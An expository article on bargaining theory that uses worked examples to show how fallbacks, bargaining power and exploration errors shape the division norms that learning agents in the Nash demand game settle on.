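# Disagreement points and bargaining power in norms learned by reinforcement agents

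## Bargaining problems, fallbacks and agents that learn

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can gain by agreeing but want different agreements, such as an employer and a union negotiating wages or two countries negotiating the terms of trade. The party with less to lose from a breakdown usually gets more, and much of the theory is about how much more. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form in 1950, with a model of two rational parties who know each other's preferences and reason their way to a division. Computer scientists now put learning programs in the same position. Such a program may start with no information about the other side, so it tries different demands and repeats those that brought rewards. Its fallback, which is what it receives if there is no deal, can still affect the division, but only through what the program experiences.

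### Ten units and two agents

Suppose two agents can divide 10 units of a good if they agree on how to split them. If they don't agree, agent 1 gets 4 units elsewhere, which it would give up by agreeing, and agent 2 gets nothing. Let u₁ and u₂ be the agents' payoffs, or utilities, which measure how much each agent values an outcome. For now, an agent's utility is the number of units it ends up with.

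The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the agents can reach by agreement, here all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 10 or less. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree, here (4, 0). Each agent's payoff in that pair is its fallback. The surplus is the total that an agreement yields beyond the fallbacks, here 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 units. An outside option is a payoff that an agent can take only by leaving the negotiation for good, although some economists use the term for the fallback itself.

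Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that the disagreement point differs from every other outcome because either agent can bring it about alone by refusing, while an agreement needs the consent of both. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and disagreement leaves agent 1 with 4 and agent 2 with 0. Agent 1 will not take less than 4, so agent 2 can get at most 6. Every division from 4 and 6 to 10 and 0 is still possible.

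The theory also lets the parties agree on a lottery. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected payoff halfway between their payoffs from the two outings. Because lotteries make these intermediate payoffs possible, theorists take the feasible set to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

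### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from the feasible set of every such problem. The rule that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, arrived at is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over the fallbacks,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

In the ten-unit problem, if agent 1 gets x units, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x). It equals 5 at x = 5, 8 at x = 6, 9 at x = 7, and 8 at x = 8. The Nash solution therefore gives 7 units to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, so each agent gets its fallback plus half of the surplus. The solution takes this form whenever utility equals units (or money) and the agents can split the total in any way above their fallbacks. In these cases, an extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to an agent's final share.

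Nash derived the product rule from four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution might satisfy, and he proved that no other rule satisfies them all. Pareto optimality means that no other feasible agreement would make one agent better off without making the other worse off, so the agents divide all ten units. Symmetry means that if the feasible set and the fallbacks look the same from both sides, the payoffs are equal. Nash took this axiom to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance means that multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the agreement, since utilities have no natural unit or zero. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the agents would choose some agreement from a large feasible set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

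The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that both fallbacks are 0 and the product is largest at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2, because the line from such a point to (1, 1) would contain feasible points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region with the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its edge. Symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice in that region. Since the original feasible set also contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the choice there too.

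Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. An agent's best attainable gain is the most it could get while the other still received its fallback, minus its own fallback. Their solution is the efficient agreement that gives both agents the same fraction of their best gains. In the ten-unit problem, agent 1 could get at most 10 and agent 2 at most 6, which is a gain of 6 for each. Equal fractions mean each gains 3 units, so this solution is also 7 and 3.

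The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky theories share three axioms: efficiency (in a slightly weaker form), symmetry and scale invariance (Rachmilevitch, 2010, *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*). Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Roughly, this axiom requires that if the feasible set changes so that agent 2 could have at least as much as before at every payoff agent 1 might get, while agent 1's best payoff stays the same, then agent 2 should not end up with less.

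The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose both fallbacks are 0. In one problem, the edge of the feasible set runs in a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75), then in another straight line to (1, 0). In a second problem, it runs in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), then drops vertically to (1, 0). The second problem is at least as good for agent 2 at every payoff of agent 1. But the Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), so agent 2's payoff falls by 0.05 even though its possibilities have improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, agent 2's payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.77.

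The dispute is over whether alternatives that nobody chooses should affect the agreement. Nash defended his axiom by arguing that two people who would call an agreement fair with many alternatives open should be willing to promise not to pursue those alternatives, and that such a promise only makes the set smaller. The opposing argument is that an agent who gives up a great deal by settling has some claim to compensation, so the best outcome it could have hoped for is relevant even if it is never reached. Both arguments have some merit, and the ten-unit problem cannot decide between them because both rules give the same answer there.

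### A case in which the answers differ

They differ when the agents value the good in different ways. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, gives the example of a pie of size 1 and fallbacks of 0 for both agents. Agent 1's utility is its share, x, and agent 2's is √(1 − x), the square root of what is left. The square root makes agent 2 risk averse. Half the pie for certain gives it a utility of about 0.71, while an even chance of the whole pie or nothing gives it an expected utility of 0.5.

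The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so agent 1 gets 2/3 of the pie, or 0.667. Kıbrıs gets the same number for the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff rate. Agent 1, the less risk-averse party, does better because agent 2's gain is the square root of its share. If one hundredth of the pie moves to agent 1 from an even split, agent 1's gain rises by about 2 percent, while agent 2's falls by only about 1 percent. The product keeps rising with further transfers until the two percentages match at x = 2/3.

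The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum utility. Either agent would get utility 1 from the whole pie, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618. Agent 1 still gets more than half, but less than under the Nash solution.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the gap to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution giving up scale invariance, but the solution is scale invariant. Doubling agent 2's utilities doubles both its gain and its best attainable gain, so the ratio between them stays the same. Scale invariance covers changes of unit and of zero, but not nonlinear changes such as taking a square root, which affects both solutions. It affects them differently because of the axiom on which they differ.

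If agent 1 now has a fallback of 0.4 and nothing else changes, the Nash solution maximises (x − 0.4)√(1 − x). The same calculation gives 2(1 − x) = x − 0.4, so x = 0.8. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, agent 1 can gain at most 0.6, and agent 2 can gain at most √0.6 because agent 1 must keep at least 0.4 of the pie. Giving both agents the same fraction of their maximum gain requires (x − 0.4)/0.6 = √(1 − x)/√0.6, so x is about 0.771.

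| Agent 1's fallback | Agent 1's share, Nash | Agent 1's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.771 |

In both columns, agent 1 gets its fallback plus the same fraction of the remaining pie as it got of the whole pie without a fallback. The fallback of 0.4 adds 0.133 to its share under Nash and 0.153 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both gains are proportionally smaller than in the ten-unit problem, where agent 1 gained half a unit for each unit of fallback. Agent 1 was already getting more than half of any surplus, so it gains less when part of the surplus becomes a guaranteed payment.

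However, a better fallback does not always raise an agent's payoff. Rachmilevitch discusses disagreement point monotonicity, a condition under which an agent's payoff must strictly rise when its fallback rises, unless both agents can have their best payoffs at once. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition, but the Nash solution satisfies only a weaker version, in which the payoff cannot fall but may stay the same.

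Nash's own 1950 example is a case of this. Bill and Jack barter goods without money, and under the Nash solution Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. With Nash's utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Suppose a neighbour promises Bill something worth 1 to him if the trade falls through. The product of gains at this trade drops from 60 to 55, but it is still the highest available, so Bill gets exactly what he got before. Because the trade is at a corner of the feasible set, his fallback would have to improve by more than 2 to change it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the agreement includes a small chance that Jack keeps his knife. The neighbour's promise reduces that chance and raises Bill's gain, measured from his original goods, from about 11.2 to about 11.6.

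In bargaining theory, how much a better fallback changes an agent's share depends on the shape of the feasible set. If an experimenter slightly improves one agent's fallback and the division stays the same, that result does not by itself contradict the Nash solution.

### What the two numbers leave out

Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to describe what negotiators will do and using it to recommend an agreement, as an arbitrator might. Nash mostly had description in mind, though he also called the agreed points "fair bargains". The distinction matters because an axiom can be plausible for one purpose and not the other, and because a division can be predictable, or even stable, without anyone having shown that it is fair.

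In either use, the solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Critics have objected that two negotiations with the same payoffs therefore have the same solution, whatever else differs between them. In the ten-unit problem, agent 1's fallback of 4 might come from its savings or from a subsidy that agent 2 pays for, and the solution is 7 and 3 in both cases. Nash's first model also excludes threats, because it covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. His 1953 theory of threats drops this restriction.

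Symmetry is a further restriction. If the parties are not equally good at bargaining, or the procedure favours one of them, equal treatment is no longer plausible as a description. Theorists handle this by removing the symmetry axiom. What remains is the family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

for some number p between 0 and 1. The exponent p stands for whatever power agent 1 has that the fallbacks do not capture, and p = 1/2 gives back the ordinary Nash solution. With ten units and fallbacks of 4 and 0, agent 1 gets 4 + 6p. If p is 2/3, the division is 8 and 2.

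The exponent describes an advantage without explaining it. An outcome of 8 and 2, for example, fits fallbacks of 4 and 0 with p = 2/3, fallbacks of 6 and 0 with p = 1/2, and fallbacks of 0 and 0 with p = 0.8. The division alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. To find the source of agent 1's advantage, one has to know the fallbacks independently, or change one of them and observe the result. This is comparatively easy with programs, since the experimenter sets the payoffs.

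### The demand game and its many stable divisions

The agents have had no moves to make so far, but in the Nash demand game each makes one. Both agents demand a share at the same time. If the two demands are compatible, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each gets its fallback.

Suppose the agents divide the same ten units, with fallbacks of 4 and 0, by demanding whole units. Agent 1 demands 7 and agent 2 demands 3. If agent 1 demanded 8 instead, the demands would total 11 and it would get its fallback of 4. If it demanded 6, it would get 6. Likewise, agent 2 would get 0 if it demanded 4 and 2 if it demanded 2. Neither agent can gain by changing its demand while the other's stays the same, so the division is payoff-stable. Game theorists call the pair of demands a Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, similarly defines a Nash equilibrium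 for learning agents as a set of policies in which no agent can improve its expected return by changing its own policy while the others remain fixed.

Many divisions besides the Nash solution are payoff-stable, including demands of 5 and 5 and demands of 9 and 1. Every division of the full ten units that gives agent 1 at least 4 is payoff-stable, so there are seven such divisions in whole units. If both fallbacks were 0, there would be eleven. Agent 1's better fallback therefore removes the four divisions in which it would get 3 or less and does not affect the rest. Failure to agree can also be payoff-stable. If both agents demand all ten units, they get their fallbacks, and neither can do better by asking for less, since only a demand of 0 would be compatible with the other's.

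(The name causes some confusion. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no single agent gains by departing. The Nash solution is the one division that maximises the product of gains. In the demand game the second is an instance of the first, along with many others.)

Nash tried to close this gap in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a RAND paper published in a journal three years later. The paper reaches a solution in two ways, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a game in which each side chooses its moves separately. The second approach makes the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so a greedier demand carries a slightly higher risk of failure. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach the Nash solution. That result depends on players weighing the risk correctly. Without this result, or something like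 it, the demand game does not single out 7 and 3, and anyone who predicts 7 and 3 needs another reason for doing so.

### Learning to divide

Two agents can reach a particular division through trial-and-error learning. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes reinforcement learning as the problem of how an agent should act to maximise its reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay. It learns by raising the probability of actions that have brought it more reward.

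One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. Suppose agent 1 estimates that demanding 7 is worth 5 units, ignoring later rounds. It demands 7 and agent 2 demands 3, so agent 1's reward is 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reward, to 5.2. The next time agent 1 demands 7, agent 2 demands 5. The demands clash, so agent 1 gets its fallback of 4 and the estimate falls to 5.08. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random, because otherwise it would never find out what the others are worth. Other methods adjust the policy directly, without a table, taking small steps in the direction that raises the expected reward.

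The calculation does not include agent 2's preferences, agent 2's fallback or the product of gains. These can influence agent 1 only through what agent 2 demands. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models the repeated game in this way, from the standpoint of a single player who has no information about the opponent's current demand or preferences. The state begins as a pair of earlier demands, and each player adjusts its next demand to the one it expects from the other. The players exchange no offers, but if one took little in the last round, the other may demand more in the next. The paper calls this indirect negotiation.

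The other player often comes from self-play, in which an agent learns against copies of itself or against agents that are learning alongside it. The simplest kind of learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is exactly right if the other agent's policy is frozen but wrong if that agent is learning too. In the example above, agent 1's estimate for the demand of 7 averages over agent 2's past behavior. If agent 2 has since learned to ask for 5, the estimate is out of date, and agent 2 may have changed its demand again by the time agent 1 corrects it.

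Even so, two such learners can settle on a split. Suppose that early in training agent 2 happens to demand 3 more often than any other amount. Agent 1 finds that demanding 7 usually earns 7 and demanding 8 usually earns 4, so it comes to demand 7. Agent 2 then earns 3 by demanding 3, 2 by demanding 2, and nothing by demanding 4. It therefore demands 3 even more often, which gives agent 1 more reason to demand 7. If early luck had favoured demands of 5, the same process could have ended at 5 and 5.

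A division that agents reach in this way is a learned norm, meaning that they settle on it through repeated play and each keeps to it because of what the others do. A program hard-coded to demand 3 is not following a norm, because it would demand 3 whatever its partner did. An experimenter can test for a norm by replacing the partner with one that reliably demands 5 and continuing training. An agent that was following a norm will drift towards a new demand.

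Steady behaviour does not prove payoff stability either. Two learners may stop experimenting too early and keep demanding 6 and 3, leaving one unit that either could have claimed. The direct test is to freeze one agent, try every demand the other could make, and check whether any would raise its payoff.

More sophisticated learners still face the problem of many stable divisions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that two agents who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to those beliefs will eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium, but in the demand game this doesn't determine which one. In the Nash-Q algorithm, each agent calculates an equilibrium from its current estimates at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when there are several equilibria, the agents may select different ones, and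 learning then diverges. For example, if agent 1 acts on a 7–3 split in a given round while agent 2 acts on a 5–5 split, their demands add up to 12 and both get their fallbacks.

### The reward for failing to agree

A human negotiator usually finds a fallback in the world, such as another job or buyer, but in a simulation the designer sets a learning agent's fallback by deciding what reward follows if the agents do not agree. Garrido-Merchán calls this reward a number that the designer must specify and usually leaves implicit.

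Models often set the disagreement point at zero. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), two Q-learning agents divide a total of 1 in the ultimatum game, in which one player makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is below the responder's threshold, both get 0. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, the lowest permitted demand is 1 but possible profits start at 0, so the agents get nothing when their demands clash. These are ordinary choices, but they give the two agents equal fallbacks, and an agent that refuses loses everything it could have gained.

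Setting the reward for failure to 0 can change the agreement as well as the notation. Theorists also set fallbacks to zero, a convention that Baumann mentions and Nash used in 1950, but they do it by subtracting an agent's fallback from all of its payoffs. In the ten-unit problem, this means subtracting 4 from agent 1's payoffs for both agreement and disagreement. Scale invariance guarantees that the agreement is the same, so agent 1 still gets 7 units. If a designer instead sets the reward for failure to 0 and leaves the rewards for agreement as plain shares, agent 1 loses its fallback of 4, and the Nash solution becomes 5 and 5.

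Penalties need the same care. Suppose two agents divide ten units, each agent's reward is its share, and the designer adds a penalty for failing to agree. A penalty of 1 for both agents leaves the Nash solution at 5 and 5. A penalty of 2 for agent 2 alone moves it to 6 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, although the designer may have meant only to speed up training. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves less, to about 5.45 and 4.55, because agent 1 can never get more than ten units, however large agent 2's penalty is.

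In richer environments, the fallback may not be specified anywhere in the code. If the agents keep acting after a negotiation fails, gathering resources or dealing with someone else, the fallback is whatever they earn from then on. It depends on the map, the time limit, the discount factor and how well the agents have learned to manage without each other, so it can change during training even though the rewards written in the code stay the same.

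## How a better fallback becomes a learned norm

An agent that demands too much gets its fallback, so it loses less from a failed demand when its fallback is better. An agent with a fallback of 4 can therefore risk demanding more than an agent that would get nothing. If it does so often enough, its partners come to expect high demands and lower their own.

Most research on this process uses agents that, unlike the Q-learners described above, don't learn from their own rewards. These agents know the payoffs of the game and remember what their recent partners demanded. They assume the next partner will behave like the remembered ones and choose the demand that would have earned the most against them, which economists call a best reply.

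### When a high demand is worth the risk

Suppose two agents divide ten units and each can demand only a low amount L, a medium amount M = 5 or a high amount H, where L and H add up to 10. An agent that demands L always gets L, because L is compatible with every demand the other can make. An agent with fallback D that demands H gets H if the other demands L, and D otherwise. If p is the probability that the other demands L, then H is worth pH + (1 − p)D on average. This is more than L when

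p > (L − D)/(H − D).

With L = 4 and H = 6, an agent with no fallback prefers H to L only if it expects a low demand more than two times in three, a threshold of 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.5 with a fallback of 2 and to 0 with a fallback of 4. An agent with a fallback of 4 prefers H if there is any chance of a low demand, since it gets 4 even when its demand fails.

An agent that raises its demand from medium (M) to high (H) gains one unit if its partner demands low (L) and loses 5 − D if its partner demands M. An agent that moves from L to M gains one unit unless its partner demands H, in which case the agent loses 4 − D.

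| Fallback D | H beats L if the chance of L is above | H beats M if L is more likely than M by a factor above | M beats L if the chance of H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three conditions become easier to meet as D rises. A better fallback therefore makes an agent more willing both to demand H and to hold out for an equal split against a partner who often demands H.

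The equal split and the two unequal divisions all remain payoff-stable as long as both fallbacks are below L. A fallback of 2 therefore rules out none of them, but it changes how much evidence an agent needs before it raises or lowers its demand, and so which division a pair is likely to reach. If an agent's fallback D is above L, demanding L is never its best choice, so the division in which it gets L is no longer stable.

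### How a fallback can reverse a convention

In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) illustrate the effect with two players who each remember four rounds. The demands are again 4, 5 and 6. Player 1 remembers Player 2 demanding M, H, H and H, while Player 2 remembers Player 1 demanding L all four times.

If both fallbacks are 0, Player 1 would have earned a total of 16 over the remembered rounds by demanding L, 5 by demanding M and nothing by demanding H, so it demands L. Player 2 would have earned 16, 20 and 24 respectively, so it demands H. The new round reinforces these choices, and from then on Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 6.

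If Player 1 instead has a fallback of 4, M would have earned 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 against the same memory, while L and H would each have earned 16. Player 1 therefore demands M, which clashes with Player 2's demand of H. Player 1 gets 4, the same as it would have got by demanding L, and Player 2 gets nothing.

In round 2, Player 1 remembers four high demands. Each of its three options would have earned 16 against these, so it picks one at random. Player 2 remembers L, L, L and M. Against these, M would have earned 20 and H 18. LaCroix and O'Connor's table gives 17 instead of 20 for M, so in their version Player 2 demands H again. The table below uses the corrected figure and assumes that Player 1 picks H in round 2.

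| Round | Player 1 remembers | Player 1 demands | Player 2 remembers | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, H, H, H | M | L, L, L, L | H |
| 2 | H, H, H, H | H (random) | L, L, L, M | M |
| 3 | H, H, H, M | M | L, L, M, H | L |
| 4 | H, H, M, L | M or H (tied) | L, M, H, M | L |
| 5 | H, M, L, L | H | M, H, M, then M or H | L |

After round 5, Player 1 always demands H and Player 2 always demands L, reversing the earlier convention. If Player 1 picks L or M in round 2 instead, the players settle on the equal split. If the three picks are equally likely, Player 1 ends up with 5 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, whereas without a fallback it was certain to end up with 4.

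The correction changes how the players reach the outcome, but it supports LaCroix and O'Connor's conclusion that the fallback makes a previously impossible outcome possible. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both versions of the game. Player 2 concedes because its memory has filled up with demands that Player 1 could make without losing anything.

### Unequal norms between equal groups

In a population, agents meet many partners and may treat each one according to that partner's group. An unequal norm can then develop even if the groups have identical fallbacks, so any claim about the effect of fallbacks has to account for this.

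Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, studied 100 agents, 50 with a dark tag and 50 with a light one. The tags did not affect payoffs or abilities. In each match, two agents demanded 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than the whole pie. Agents remembered their last 20 encounters and could respond differently to dark and light partners. They usually chose the best reply to the demands they remembered, but made a random demand 20 percent of the time.

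Different starting states led to different norms. In one run, after 225 periods, agents split the pie equally within each group, but when the groups met, dark agents demanded 70 percent and light agents demanded 30. Each side correctly expected the other's demand, so neither had a reason to change. In another run, after 260 periods, dark agents dominated light agents in the same way, but the light agents had not settled on a norm among themselves. They kept alternating between high and low demands, which left many pies unshared or only partly claimed.

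Axtell and colleagues proved that equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run if memories are long enough, the population is large relative to memory length, and random demands are rare. The time this takes depends on the population. In a version with no tags, 10 agents, and 10 percent random demands, a population with a memory of 13 encounters needed more than 100,000 periods on average to move from constant conflict to equal division. The researchers did not measure how long populations take to leave an unequal norm between groups, because such exits were too rare to study systematically even with ten agents of each type. An unequal norm can therefore last longer than any practical experiment even if it is not the most stable norm.

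A single run in which the group with the better fallback comes out ahead is weak evidence that the fallback made the difference, because that group would sometimes come out ahead by luck. To find the effect of the fallback, an experimenter has to run the model many times and compare how often each group gets the larger share.

### A few strong members can advantage a whole group

Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor made this comparison in 2017, in a model where every member of one group has a higher fallback than every member of the other. LaCroix and O'Connor report that this difference makes the stronger group more likely to end up demanding H.

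LaCroix and O'Connor asked what happens if only a few members of a group are stronger. In their main model, everyone has a fallback of 0 except a handful of group B members, whose fallback, D, ranges from 0 to half a unit above L. The agents start with no memories and best-reply to what they have seen of the other group. LaCroix and O'Connor varied the population from 10 to 100 agents and the memory from 5 to 20 encounters, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

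In a population of ten with one strong member in group B, raising D made all the members of B more likely to end up demanding H and less likely to end up demanding L. The effect appeared at fallbacks well below 4, where the strong member would still accept a low share if that were the norm. It was smaller when one strong member belonged to a larger group, but four strong members in a population of 40 had a greater effect than one in ten.

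The advantage spreads because the A agents generalise. An A agent that meets a strong member of B sees high or medium demands more often, and it learns to demand less from every member of B. The other members' best reply is then to demand more, so they end up with a larger share even though they, like their partners, would get nothing if bargaining failed.

LaCroix and O'Connor tested this explanation by changing who learns from whom. In one variant, agents met random partners from the other group for some number of rounds before staying with one. When agents were paired from the first round, only the strong members had an advantage. When they spent 100 rounds meeting at random and D was 4.5, 90 percent of B's strong members and 31 percent of its ordinary members ended up demanding H. The 31 percent is about twice what LaCroix and O'Connor would expect with no difference in power. The ordinary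 members therefore benefited because of the period in which A agents could confuse them with the strong ones.

The advantage also persisted when agents kept a separate memory of each partner, as long as they relied on their experience of the group when meeting someone new. In another variant, both groups had four strong members in a population of 40, but B's strong members interacted twice as often as everyone else, and group B gained an advantage. A group's average fallback is therefore not enough to predict the norm, which also depends on whose demands the other group sees.

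LaCroix and O'Connor also drew each agent's fallback from a distribution with an average of 3 in one group and 2 in the other. The distributions overlapped, so some agents in the weaker group had better fallbacks than their partners. The stronger group still did better overall, and an agent from the weaker group could get the smaller share even when it had the better fallback. The Nash solution, applied to that pair alone, would give that agent the larger share.

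### People also respond less than the theory predicts

LaCroix and O'Connor connect this result to housework. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled married couples as bargainers whose fallbacks are their prospects after a divorce. In these models, the partner with better prospects does less of the housework, and partners with equal prospects share it equally. In practice, women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of it. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that a convention between men and women as groups may outweigh the bargaining positions within a couple.

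That explanation is possible, but the evidence also fits another. Earnings are only part of a fallback. As LaCroix and O'Connor note, women more often have custody of children after a divorce and have worse prospects of remarrying, so a couple with equal wages may still have unequal fallbacks.

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets the fallbacks and tells participants what they are. The economists Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich found that agreements in such experiments respond to fallbacks, but less than theory predicts. Unmeasured fallbacks can't easily explain this weaker response. Participants may bring a habit of equal sharing, which would make them behave somewhat like LaCroix and O'Connor's agents, who apply what they learned from earlier partners to the present one.

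### Which division survives mistakes

LaCroix and O'Connor's agents never make random demands, so a population that has settled on a norm stays there. If agents occasionally make mistakes, a run of them can move the population to another norm, and some norms are harder to dislodge than others. In 1993, the economist Peyton Young used this idea to show how a population could arrive at the Nash solution without anyone calculating it. In his model, members of two groups play the demand game. They sample some of the other group's past demands and choose the best reply to that sample, with a small chance of error. As errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at or near the Nash solution.

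In the ten-unit problem with fallbacks of 4 and 0, suppose the norm is 7 for the first group and 3 for the second, and some members of the second group mistakenly demand 4. A member of the first group that keeps demanding 7 gets only its fallback of 4 when it meets one of them, whereas demanding 6 gets it 6 in either case. It does better by demanding 6 if more than a third of the demands in its sample are for 4. By the same reasoning, a member of the second group does better by lowering its demand to 2 if more than a third of the demands in its sample are for 8.

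It takes only a quarter to make the first group concede at a norm of 8 and 2, or to make the second group concede at 6 and 4. The 7–3 split, which is the Nash solution, is harder to dislodge than either of these neighbours.

More generally, an agent concedes a small amount when the share of greedy demands in its sample exceeds that amount divided by its gain over its fallback. An agent with a lot to lose gives way sooner. A better fallback reduces what the agent has to lose at any given division, so it takes more mistakes to push the agent down. The two sides are equally hard to push when their gains are equal, which is where the product of the gains is largest. (Mistakes in the other direction, where agents ask for too little, can also dislodge a norm, but they have to be far more common if demands can vary in small steps.)

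Sample size also affects the division. If members of the first group sample twice as many past demands as members of the second, they need to see twice as many mistakes before they concede. Young's model then leads to a weighted Nash solution with a larger exponent for the better-informed group. With twice the sample, p is 2/3 and the ten units divide into 8 and 2. The exponent therefore has a cause, sample size, that an experimenter can measure separately from the fallbacks.

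Young's agents are short-sighted. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. These agents sometimes gained an advantage, but the Nash solution remained the long-run outcome as long as everyone was equally well informed about past play. Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, also found a strong tendency towards the Nash solution in evolutionary models where the parties' positions are asymmetric.

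These results describe the very long run, while LaCroix and O'Connor's percentages describe where populations first settle. The two outcomes can differ until enough mistakes have accumulated.

### The kind of mistake can decide the norm

The long-run outcome also depends on the rules of the game and on which mistakes agents make. In a contract game, two agents each name a contract from a list. If they name the same one, they get the payoffs it specifies. Otherwise, they get their fallbacks. In an example from *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009), the fallbacks are 0 and the three contracts pay the first and second groups (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1).

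The products of the payoffs are 300, 240 and 36, so the Nash solution is (5, 60). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (12, 20), because 12 is a third of 36 and 20 is a third of 60.

Suppose everyone uses (12, 20). If members of the first group name (5, 60) by mistake, members of the second group could get 60 instead of 20. They switch once a quarter of the first group makes this mistake, so the first group ends up worse off because of its own errors. Naidu and colleagues consider this implausible in a conflict over shares. They instead treat errors as intentional, meaning that agents depart from the norm only towards contracts that would benefit their own group. The second group then has to name (5, 60), and the first group gives in only when 71 percent of the second group does so.

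The table gives the share of one group that must depart from the norm before the other group changes contract.

| Change of contract | Random errors | Intentional errors |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) to (12, 20) | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| (5, 60) to (36, 1) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| (12, 20) to (5, 60) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (12, 20) to (36, 1) | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| (36, 1) to (5, 60) | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| (36, 1) to (12, 20) | 0.05 | 0.75 |

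To find the long-run outcome, one calculates, for each contract, the smallest total of errors in any set of moves that leads to it from both of the others. The contract with the lowest total prevails as errors become rare. With random errors, the totals are 0.17 for (12, 20), 0.27 for (5, 60) and 0.37 for (36, 1), so the population settles on (12, 20), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With intentional errors, the totals are 1.46 for (5, 60), 1.50 for (12, 20) and 1.69 for (36, 1), so it settles by a narrow margin on (5, 60), the Nash solution.

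Whether a better fallback helps also depends on the kind of error. Suppose the first group gets 4 instead of 0 whenever the agents name different contracts. Under random errors, the outcome stays at (12, 20). Under intentional errors, it moves from (5, 60) to (12, 20), which raises the first group's payoff from 5 to 12. So if a better fallback leaves the division unchanged, one possible reason is how the agents explore.

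In the Nash demand game, by contrast, both kinds of error lead to the same outcome, because the mistakes that most easily dislodge a division are excessive demands, which agents would also make on purpose. But group size matters when errors are intentional. Naidu and colleagues find that the outcome then favours the smaller group, because random variation is more likely to push the share of its members who deviate above the critical level.

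### An option to work alone

In the models so far, agents always negotiate and receive their fallbacks if the negotiation fails. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, instead lets each agent first choose whether to cooperate or work alone. An agent working alone earns a fixed amount, while an agent that tries to cooperate with someone working alone gets nothing. If both cooperate, they produce a pie and each demands a third, a half or two thirds of it. If their demands add up to more than the whole pie, both get nothing.

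Wagner's agents belong to a single population, and a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Without the option of working alone, the population can settle into an unequal pattern in which half of the agents demand a third of the pie and half demand two thirds. The modest agents always get their third, while the greedy ones get two thirds half of the time and nothing otherwise, so both average a third.

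If working alone yields more than a third of the pie (about 1.33 for a pie of 4), it does better than either demand, and the unequal pattern breaks down. Equal division can still last as long as working alone yields less than half the pie.

Even a less valuable option has some effect. In the demand game by itself, about 72 percent of Wagner's random starting points led to equal division. Among populations that came to cooperate in the combined game, equal division was more common than that at every option value he tried. The remaining populations ended up working alone, so a good option can also prevent cooperation.

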